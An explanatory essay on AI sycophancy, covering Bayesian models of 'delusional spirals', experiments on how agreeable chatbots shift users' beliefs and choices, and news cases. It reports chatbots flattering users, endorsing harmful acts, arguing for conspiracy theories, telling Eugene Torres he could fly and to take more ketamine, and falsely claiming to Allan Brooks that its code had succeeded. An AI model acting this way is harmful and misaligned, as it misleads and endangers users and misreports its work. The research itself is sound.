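In the first set of simulations, the user is naive, meaning she assumes every reply is impartial. She knows that a fact pointing to "dangerous" turns up 3/5 of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 of the time if they are safe. By Bayes' rule, hearing such a fact multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, the ratio of those two chances, while hearing a fact pointing to "safe" divides her odds by 1.5.

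The paper presents its results mainly as charts, but these numbers can be worked out by hand. Starting from even odds, one confirmation raises the user's confidence to 60%, three raise it to 77%, and six raise it to 92%. To pass 99%, she needs odds above 99 to 1. Eleven confirmations give 86 to 1, and twelve give 130 to 1. Opposing facts cancel out, so her confidence depends on how many more confirmations one answer has than the other.

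An impartial bot will rarely make her that confident in the falsehood. Only 40% of its reports favour the falsehood, and the chance that these ever outnumber the rest by twelve is (2/3)¹², or just under 0.8%.

At π = 1, every reply confirms what the user has just said, regardless of the facts about vaccines. Her first statement is equally likely to be true or false. If she says "dangerous", the reply raises her confidence in that belief to 60%, which makes her more likely to say it again. She may still change her mind, but a user who starts with the falsehood ends up certain of it about 74% of the time. Once she has received three more confirmations of the falsehood than of the truth, that probability is 97%.

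Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot and significantly more common even at π = 0.1. They kept increasing as π rose, and at π = 1 half of the users spiraled. The other half became just as sure of the truth, but only by luck.

The result at π = 0.1 is not obvious, because at that rate most of the bot's reports favour the truth whatever the user believes. Reports favour the falsehood more often than the truth only when the user's belief in the falsehood exceeds 0.4 + 0.1/π. This threshold is 60% at π = 0.5, one confirmation away from the user's starting belief, but it is above 100% when π is below one in six. At such low rates, sycophancy does its damage by prolonging runs of misleading reports that begin by chance.

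Some of the harm at higher rates could come from the invented facts rather than from flattery. A separate simulation tested this with a bot that invented facts at random and ignored the user's opinion. This bot also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every π above zero. At π = 1 its reports are equivalent to coin tosses, and the chance that reports supporting the falsehood outnumber the others by twelve at some point in 100 tosses is about 23%, compared with one half for the flattering bot. The flattering bot causes more spirals because each confirmation changes what the user says next, which in turn changes what the bot tells her.

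How sycophantic real assistants are in this sense is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues give 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate, based on tests of leading models by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. However, Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a narrower result from the same tests: after the user disagreed, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The choice of estimate matters because, if the conversation could continue forever, about 31% of naive users would eventually spiral at π = 0.5, but only about 6% at π = 0.15. Neither test result measures exactly what π represents.

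### How true statements can mislead

To test the remedy of stopping the chatbot from making things up, Chandra and colleagues simulated a "factual" sycophant, which must report one of the two real facts but can choose which. They liken it to a chatbot that looks up its claims and cites sources, but whose training still rewards user approval.

If π = 1 and the user voices the false view, the bot can support her whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial bot would support her only 40% of the time. If she voices the true view instead, the bot reports a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time.

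Let *b* be her current belief in the falsehood. The chance that the next report favours it is then

0.64*b* + 0.16(1 − *b*) = 0.16 + 0.48*b*

For an undecided user, this probability is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. But it exceeds 50% once *b* is above about 71%, and from then on she can expect to hear more support for the falsehood than for the truth, even though everything she hears is true. Two facts that support the falsehood raise an undecided user's confidence in it to 69%, and three raise it to 77%, so a short run of them early in the conversation can be enough to take her past 71%.

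In a conversation of unlimited length with the factual bot, about 15% of naive users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with under 0.8% with an impartial bot and half with one that invents facts. In the simulations, the factual bot also caused fewer spirals than the inventing one, but its rate rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

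The naive user mistakenly treats each fact as a random draw from the world, when the bot picked it to suit her. Batista and Griffiths analyse a similar error with a bot that generates whatever evidence would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. A user who treats this evidence as independent is reasoning in a circle, because her own hypothesis produced it. They prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis stays exactly where it started, while each individual grows surer of something. If a falsehood had a 30% chance of being true given the original evidence, about 30% of users would end up convinced of it in the long run. A survey that tracked only average opinion would show no change, even as individuals moved to opposite extremes. The averaging model of writing style could not produce this kind of polarisation.

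### What a warning changes

The second remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. The "informed" user in the simulations knows exactly how a sycophantic bot picks its replies, but not how often the bot is sycophantic (π). She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then revises her estimate of it along with her belief about vaccines.

On average, these users learned how sycophantic their bot was. Those with a very sycophantic bot discounted its replies and stayed near 50% confidence, while those with a mostly impartial one moved towards the truth. Spirals were much rarer than among naive users at every π. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but declined from 0.6 upwards, because users can easily recognise such constant agreement.

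When the researchers combined the two remedies, the rate again stayed below that of naive users, but it rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. For informed users, the factual sycophant was more dangerous than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect statistically than invention, and a simple calculation supports this. The table gives the chance that a reply supports the view the user has just expressed.

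| Type of bot | If her view is false | If her view is true |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% |
| Always sycophantic, real facts only | 64% | 84% |
| Always sycophantic, invents facts | 100% | 100% |

A user who is sure that vaccines are dangerous hears support from the factual sycophant 64% of the time. That is close to the 60% she would expect from an impartial bot if she were right, and exactly what she would expect if she were right and one reply in six were sycophantic. The inventing bot agrees with her 100% of the time, so she cannot mistake it for an impartial one.

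The simulated user could expose the factual sycophant by arguing the other side. If she said that vaccines were safe, it would support her 84% of the time, whereas if vaccines really were dangerous, a bot that flattered in one reply out of six would support her only 44% of the time. But she voices opinions in proportion to her belief in them, so by the time she is nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous, she hardly ever says they are safe. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) proposes a similar check for real users, who would start several separate conversations from an undecided position, lean slightly one way or the other, and see whether the bot offers conflicting evidence.

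Chandra and colleagues describe some of the increases in risk over the impartial baseline as small when users have been warned, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. For an initially undecided user to reach 99% confidence in a falsehood, her conversation must be at least 99 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. When the claim is false, such conversations can happen at most once in 99 times. So if the user understands the bot exactly right, her chance of spiralling, averaged over all the values of π she considered possible, is at most about 1%.

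A warning therefore works very well for this ideal user. The researchers stress the cases where it still fails, quoting OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman's point that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. They compare the situation to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. I worry more about the gap between this user and a real one. The ideal user knows exactly how the bot selects its replies, whereas a public warning could tell people little more than that chatbots tend to flatter.

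### Whether real people would do worse

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users as a theoretical upper bound on how robust humans can be. They argue that if even a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, it is unsurprising that people are too. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* infers that real people should be expected to fare worse, but cautions that they may behave very differently from the model.

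Strictly, the upper bound does not follow, because someone who ignores chatbots entirely can never spiral because of one. She also learns nothing from them, but the spiral rate doesn't count that as an error. A perfect reasoner accepts a small risk of being misled in order to learn from evidence, while a stubborn or inattentive person may not. A user who gave each report half its proper weight would need 23 net confirmations to reach 99% confidence, instead of 12.

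The naive user is also ideal in only a limited sense. She is certain that the bot is impartial, so no amount of agreement can make her suspicious. A slightly distrustful person who is much worse at calculating probabilities might do better. Still, the simulations show that sound reasoning alone is not enough protection, which is sufficient to support the researchers' practical point that delusional spirals need not be a sign of laziness or irrationality.

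#### The starting point

The user initially gives the falsehood a 50% chance, which is high for an outlandish belief. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals but doesn't change the pattern between conditions. If the user starts at 12% instead, she spirals in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, even at π = 1, because she mostly voices the truth and the bot confirms it.

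The model is therefore better at explaining how an undecided person becomes convinced than how someone comes to believe something they would once have found absurd. Real users may get there in ways the model leaves out. People can raise a suspicion far more often than their confidence in it would suggest, because it frightens or intrigues them, and a sycophantic bot would support it each time. They can also move from a modest theory to a wilder one, whereas the model's binary question only lets the user become more confident in a fixed statement.

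#### Outside sources and other people

The simulated user learns about the world only through the bot. Suppose she also came across independent facts, each with the usual 60% chance of pointing to the truth. Once she is nearly certain of the falsehood, a factual sycophant at π = 1 adds a net 0.28 confirmations of it per reply, while each independent fact removes 0.2 on average. Three independent facts for every two replies would be slightly more than enough to start lowering her confidence in the falsehood. An inventing sycophant adds a full confirmation with every reply, so it would take five independent facts per reply just to keep her confidence from rising.

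Ghosh and colleagues include outside evidence in a version of the model where belief changes continuously. Their user tends to drift back to her original position at a rate set by *r*. A feedback strength *a*, which combines how far the bot echoes her with how much she likes flattery, counteracts this drift. If she has no initial leaning, her belief returns to neutral when *a* is below 2*r*. Above that threshold, she settles into one of two opposed convictions. With *r* at 0.5, the threshold is *a* = 1, and at *a* = 2 she becomes about 90% confident in whichever conviction she settles into. Strong enough outside evidence can still dislodge a false conviction, but it must be nearly three times as strong at *a* = 2 as at *a* = 1.5.

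The two models give different results for mild sycophancy. For Chandra's naive user, any amount raises the risk, because she never forgets a confirmation and her enthusiasm never fades between conversations. In the continuous model, a small amount does no lasting harm to a user who starts without a leaning. Which result is closer to the truth depends on how quickly people's enthusiasm fades, which neither group estimated from data.

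Friends might also help, depending on who they are. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulates a social network in which each user talks to a bot and is also drawn towards their neighbours' beliefs. Without teachers, the network stayed stuck in the false belief because the neighbours were exposed to the same flattery. It escaped when a small number of well-connected "teachers" learned the truth and spread it without giving in to social pressure. If the teachers also started out mistaken, a few who learned quickly helped more than many who learned slowly, for the same overall effort. These results assume that the teachers will discover the truth and stick to it.

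#### A user who never leaves

In the original model, every conversation lasts 100 rounds. The user needs at least 12 rounds to reach the threshold, so she can't reach it in a shorter conversation. The 12-round minimum isn't a prediction, because it depends on the strength of the evidence, which was chosen arbitrarily. If every reply tripled her odds, five rounds would be enough.

A real user can also leave when a bot annoys her, which gives its developer a reason to make it more agreeable. Gallacher has extended Chandra's model so that the bot's sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction. According to Ghosh and colleagues, who summarise this work, this feedback speeds up the spiral, and a bot can become sycophantic through the interaction itself. Training on thumbs-up clicks might have a similar effect, but here the change happens within the modelled conversation.

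### A real chatbot in place of the simulated one

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, reused Chandra's framework and likelihoods but counted a conversation as a spiral once the user reached 90% confidence. In simulations of 50 rounds at π = 0.9, 53.6% of conversations met that threshold. This figure is puzzling because an undecided user has no reason to favour the falsehood over the truth, so in the original model false convictions can't form in much more than half of conversations, even at π = 1. The count may therefore include users who became sure of something true.

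The researchers also tested a system that interrupts suspected spirals, both on users who want to learn and on users who want validation. With the interruptions, 0.8% of the learners spiralled, compared with 38.7% of the validation-seekers. Much of this gap resulted from the study's design, because the researchers programmed validation-seekers to undo 60% of each correction.

In their most informative test, the researchers replaced the simulated bot with GPT-4o, set up to be highly sycophantic. Every conversation then ended in a spiral unless the researchers intervened, so a real language model can supply the steady confirmation the theory requires, at least when someone configures it to. The user was still simulated, however, and updated its beliefs on GPT-4o's replies exactly according to Bayes' rule.

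## What experiments find about users' beliefs and decisions

Experiments with real people bear on the third link in the chain, from an assistant's agreement to its users' beliefs. Two of them seem to conflict, largely because they compared the assistant with different things. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people who discussed a quarrel with an approving chatbot became more convinced that they had been right. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that an assistant biased towards people's first inclinations still made their decisions more alike.

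### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng's team first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approve of what users have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

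On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one of the results behind it. For that result, the researchers used only Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with 51% of these posters. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. However, the rates for advice requests and harmful acts exclude answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which made up most of a typical model's answers to those prompts.

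The human baseline is also open to dispute. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Meng accepted that the experiments link AI design to people's behaviour, but wrote that questions of method and interpretation remained. The researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that people use the same system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion. Each role calls for a different amount of agreement, so no single human baseline is perfect. A forum that exists to pass judgment is presumably harsher than most friends, although Cheng and colleagues report that their results held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead.

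Conlon and Schwardmann sent GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 pairs of messages about the same decision that differed in which way the user was leaning, a method that needs no human baseline. An argument was 23 percentage points more likely to appear in the reply when it supported the user's leaning. In full conversations with participants, the gap was 29 points, and 62% of the arguments supported the user. The researchers sent the same messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them favoured the user's side on average. They found no significant increase in this tendency since 2024.

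### Whether agreement makes people surer

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on the effects of this behaviour, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. Forum users had blamed that person, but participants did not know this. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the person's behaviour, then rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. Compared with participants who read the disapproving reply, those who read the approving one rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other, and less willing to make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points.

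The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Its 800 participants each discussed a past conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to approve or to disapprove. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do. Its users rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than users of the disapproving chatbot did, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

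In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the reply's approval affected their judgments just as much. Approval can also be hard to spot. A news article on the research (Stanford, 2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship, but didn't tell him he was right.

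The experiments had no neutral condition, so they do not show whether approval raised people's confidence or disapproval lowered it. Cheng and colleagues explain this omission by saying that people often read "neutral" replies as approving. It is also unclear how many participants in the live chats became surer of something false. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the team deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have been in the right.

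In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. Two were told to validate the user, either gently or strongly. The "objective" version was supposed to put accuracy first and disagree where it found a problem, while staying respectful.

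Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between versions. But confidence fell more often with the objective version (13.9% of discussions) than with the default (3.6%) or the strongly sycophantic one (9.7%). Opinions became more extreme in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26% to 28% with the others. These results suggest that part of the gap in Cheng's experiments came from criticism making people less sure. The evidence is weak, because each version had only about 50 users and the overall result for lost confidence was just short of significant after correction for multiple tests.

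Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied political attitudes in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Batista and Griffiths summarise the study as finding that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average" afterwards. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes to the study's four polarised issues. Attitudes shifted only when models were instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite, and then only sometimes.

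#### A puzzle with a hidden rule

Political opinions and quarrels rarely have a correct answer to check people's confidence against. Batista and Griffiths therefore tested their theory of circular evidence on 557 people with a puzzle that Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. A person who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the real rule.

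| Sequences the participant saw | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default assistant found the rule about as rarely as those whose assistant was told to confirm their guesses. The default assistant's examples obeyed the real rule, so it misled people only through its choice of examples, much like the factual sycophant in Chandra's simulations. Flattering language seems to have mattered less. A fifth group used an assistant that was told to praise their thinking but not told which sequences to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

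Random sequences are a demanding comparison because a single one can rule out both "goes up by two" and "even numbers that increase", whereas a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out only the first. The default assistant's disadvantage was smaller against deliberately contradictory sequences, and only just significant on a one-sided test. The size of the drop in confidence is also uncertain, because 16% of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming sequences. The experiment also does not establish that approval training caused the default behaviour. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may also have treated a stated guess as a request for verification.

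### What happens to decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann studied what people do after taking advice. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. Most of these decisions had real money at stake. In one task, participants could send any part of $3 to a stranger. The researchers doubled the amount sent, but the stranger had a 10% chance of getting nothing. Other tasks included dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

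Participants read about a task and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first discussed the task for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some chats the model had a plain conversational prompt, and in others it had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each participant did tasks in all three conditions.

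The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat with the ordinary assistant, each group moved about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other, which cut the gap by about a fifth, to 0.81. This happened even though the assistant gave people more arguments for their own side than against it. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was significant in ten of them. It widened with marginal significance in one task, which asked people what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

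Before they knew the results, 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted how a sycophantic assistant would affect users' choices. Some 82% expected it to push choices further apart, but it brought them closer together. Only 10% expected a narrowing as large as the one that occurred.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people who lean one way have often overlooked an argument for the other side. Although the assistant favoured the user, 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning, and one neglected argument can sway people more than several familiar ones. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat, so they apparently learned something. A rival explanation is that obvious flattery puts people off and makes them reconsider, but if so, more flattery should have narrowed the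 gap further.

With the extra instruction, 77% of the assistant's arguments supported the user, and the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, a difference that could easily be chance. Sycophancy did widen the gap, but only enough to offset the narrowing from the rest of the conversation. Given the margin of error, the chat could have widened the gap by at most about 0.04 standard deviations.

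Some of the reported narrowing may be an artefact. In the three tasks with only two options, almost any random change of mind brings the groups closer together. When the researchers measured participants' certainty about their choices instead of the choices themselves, the average narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations. Participants had also formed their leanings only moments earlier, mostly about unfamiliar problems, so the result is better evidence about first impressions than about long-held convictions. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is involved.

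### What happens to mistaken beliefs

Financial misconceptions are closer to the beliefs people bring to a chatbot from their own lives. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people to rate ten statements on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants did not know that all ten were common errors, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts markets. Each participant then worked on the statement they had endorsed most strongly.

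The study's main comparison included 721 people after exclusions. One group explained their belief to GPT-4o, which was instructed to engage with it but not correct it. A second group talked to a version instructed to change their minds, a third only wrote down their reasons, and a fourth did an unrelated task. Ross and colleagues counted a belief as entrenched if it moved at least 5 points further in its original direction.

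Beliefs became entrenched in 10.8% of the people who did the unrelated task (roughly 20 people) and 27.6% of those whose belief GPT-4o had only evaluated (roughly 55). Writing down one's reasons also raised the rate by about 9 points, so the assistant accounts for only about half of the 17-point increase. The version that tried to correct people did not raise entrenchment, and it moved beliefs 49 points towards the truth. However, the researchers dropped 24% of that group from the analysis, mostly under a rule about staying on topic that applied to no other group. The size of the correction is therefore less certain than the finding that the assistant's design makes a difference.

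Ross and colleagues found no significant change in average belief in the group that received an evaluation. Since more people had moved further from the truth, others had presumably moved closer to it. This resembles the steady average in Batista and Griffiths's theorem.

However, when the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the statements with no user's opinion attached, its answers varied between attempts, and on average it agreed with several of the misconceptions. It may therefore have confirmed some users' errors because its own answers contained the same errors, rather than because it was flattering them.

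#### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

Ross's corrective assistant was instructed to argue for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can argue as well for falsehoods as for the truth. In four experiments (first results appeared in January 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

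The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief started at about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The changes were similar with the ordinary GPT-4o, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. Arguments against the theory produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards disbelief, while 7% moved that far towards belief.

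In the third experiment, researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by 4.6 points, but argued against them about as well as before. In some conversations the model refused to defend the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did defend the theory, it could still mislead by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5 points in this experiment and by about 11 in the two earlier ones.

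In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when instructed to argue for it. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote a social media post before and after the chat. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people who would publicly post in its favour by 24 percentage points, but no model significantly increased that share by arguing for it. This matters for the collective loop because public writing, unlike private belief, can become training data.

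These experiments measure what a model can do when someone tells it which side to take. A sycophantic assistant instead takes the user's side, and Costello and colleagues chose participants who were undecided. The results still show that undecided users can't be counted on to resist bad arguments. They also show that the damage can be undone, since after a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims, participants in the first experiment believed their theory about 6 points less than they had at the start.

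### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data. Conlon and Schwardmann found that neither of their two assistants left people's choices further apart than having no assistant did. If they had only compared the assistants with each other, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart, and could have accurately reported that sycophancy polarises decisions. Cheng's experiments compare one kind of reply with another in this way. They can help a developer decide how an assistant should behave, but they can't show whether someone with a grievance would be better off not asking a chatbot.

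Assistants sometimes did harm without special instructions, though not in the political study. Ordinary GPT-5.1 hindered people in the number puzzle, and GPT-4o entrenched some financial errors without being told to flatter. The amount of contrary information that reaches users explains more of these results than special instructions do. Participants in the number puzzle needed to see a sequence that contradicted their guess, but seldom did. In Cheng's experiments, the approving replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant regularly raised opposing points, and across their tasks the balance of arguments predicted the assistant's effect on choices better than agreement or flattery did.

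In their data, the gap narrowed by 0.011 standard deviations less for each additional percentage point of arguments supporting the user. By a rough estimate that assumes this trend stays linear, a chat would start to widen the gap once about four-fifths of its arguments took the user's side. The more sycophantic assistant was close to that level, at 77%. The estimate also assumes that arguments about coffee prices and tax bills affect people the same way as arguments about a marriage, which nobody has checked.

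Studies that measure confidence also tend to find more apparent harm than studies that measure choices. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more certain after talking to the ordinary assistant, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer, but they also became more accurate. Because extra confidence may be justified, the number puzzle, which had a known answer, is better evidence of harm than a rise in certainty about politics. The more sycophantic assistant raised certainty further than the ordinary one but reduced errors by less, a worrying combination that measuring choices alone would not have revealed.

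#### One session or many

All these experiments tested the effect of a single session. Ross and colleagues found that the effects of their corrections were still detectable after 10 days. They also cite an earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which a conversation with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. Both results concern corrections, so we can't tell from them how long the effects of a flattering conversation last.

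The individual loop depends on users returning to the assistant with a strengthened belief, but participants in these experiments had no chance to do so over days or weeks. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no trend over the ten tasks of their session of about an hour, but each task was about something new.

They also found that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together after a chat than people who used it less. Costello's team likewise found frequent users harder to persuade in either direction, though people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. People may learn from experience to allow for an assistant's habits, but it is equally possible that people who choose to use AI often were different to begin with.

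### Whether users want more agreement

The first step in the argument is that people approve of agreement, and several of these experiments asked participants to rate the assistant. In Cheng's experiments, people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants in Costello's first experiment thought the model made stronger arguments and was more collaborative when it argued for their conspiracy theory than when it argued against it. They rated it about equally unbiased in both cases.

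Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference for sycophancy. Their participants rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the sycophantic assistant again for a later task, and the researchers honoured this choice for a random 1% of participants. People clearly preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, so the ratings were sensitive to differences in quality. Participants were less keen to consult the assistant about moral questions than about other tasks, and more keen when a task was complex or had a right answer.

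The two findings are compatible if users' approval rises with an assistant's agreement only up to a point. Cheng compared approving responses with disapproving ones, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable assistant with a very agreeable one. Naveed and Fain's four versions cover more of this range, and their ratings fit this pattern. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default scored 4.41 and 4.26. The default and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

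Ranking the versions by accuracy almost reversed their ranking by user approval, a mismatch Naveed and Fain call the accuracy-approval gap. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. Without that pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. The participants who rated the assistants were discussing policy proposals and never saw the factual test, so their ratings don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers.

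A developer who trains on ratings like these would gain little approval by making a typical assistant more sycophantic, but would lose approval by making it much less so. This pressure could keep assistants about as sycophantic as they are now, though it is weaker than a pressure to keep increasing flattery. Making an assistant much less sycophantic might also have no visible benefit. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly across versions.

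Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether participants disliked the objective version for its tone or for its readiness to disagree, because its instructions affected both. If they objected mainly to the tone, a warmer assistant could correct them just as often without losing their approval.

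## The delusional spirals reported since 2025

The delusional spirals reported since 2025 ran for weeks, unlike those single-session experiments, so they are the closest we have to direct observations of the individual loop. But they are poor evidence about causes, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

Newspapers usually call these episodes "AI psychosis". Psychosis can include hallucinations and disorganised speech as well as delusions, which the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 defines as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. "Delusion" describes most of the published cases better than "psychosis" does. A June 2026 review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, still treats "AI-induced psychosis" as a proposed construct.

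### Eugene Torres

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, started using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that we live in a digital copy of the world controlled by a powerful computer. Kashmir Hill reported what followed in The New York Times that June, and The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) includes the opening of her story.

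ChatGPT soon began treating the theory as fact. Longreads (2025) quotes it telling Torres that the world had failed to contain him and that he was waking up. It also called him one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, it suggested that he abandon his friends and family and alter his medication. Hill's story reports that it also advised him to take more ketamine, an anaesthetic that can distort perception.

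At one point Torres asked the chatbot whether he would fly if he jumped off a 19-storey building while wholly believing that he could. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, reproduces the chatbot's answer that he would not fall if he truly believed it, but Torres did not jump.

Torres eventually suspected that ChatGPT was lying and confronted it. It replied that it had lied to him, manipulated him and wanted to break him, and that it had done the same to 12 other people. There is no reason to believe this confession, which had the same dramatic detail as the earlier flattery. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user will also tend to agree with the user's accusations. But Torres took the confession seriously, and when Hill published her story he was still talking to ChatGPT. He now believed that it was sentient and that he had to protect its newfound morality.

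### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, also began with an ordinary question. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Over three weeks, he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation from that August, draws on his complete chat history.

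The tone changed when Brooks said that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, identified this as a turning point from mostly accurate answers to flattery. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that by the 36th message, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that he had "pierced the veil". That night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as a precedent.

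Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, and together they developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote some real programs to test the theory. When these made little progress, it still claimed to have succeeded, and to have found a way to break the encryption that protects payments around the world. Brooks couldn't judge the code. Terence Tao, a mathematician the newspaper consulted, found that the work mixed up the technical meanings of terms with their looser ones.

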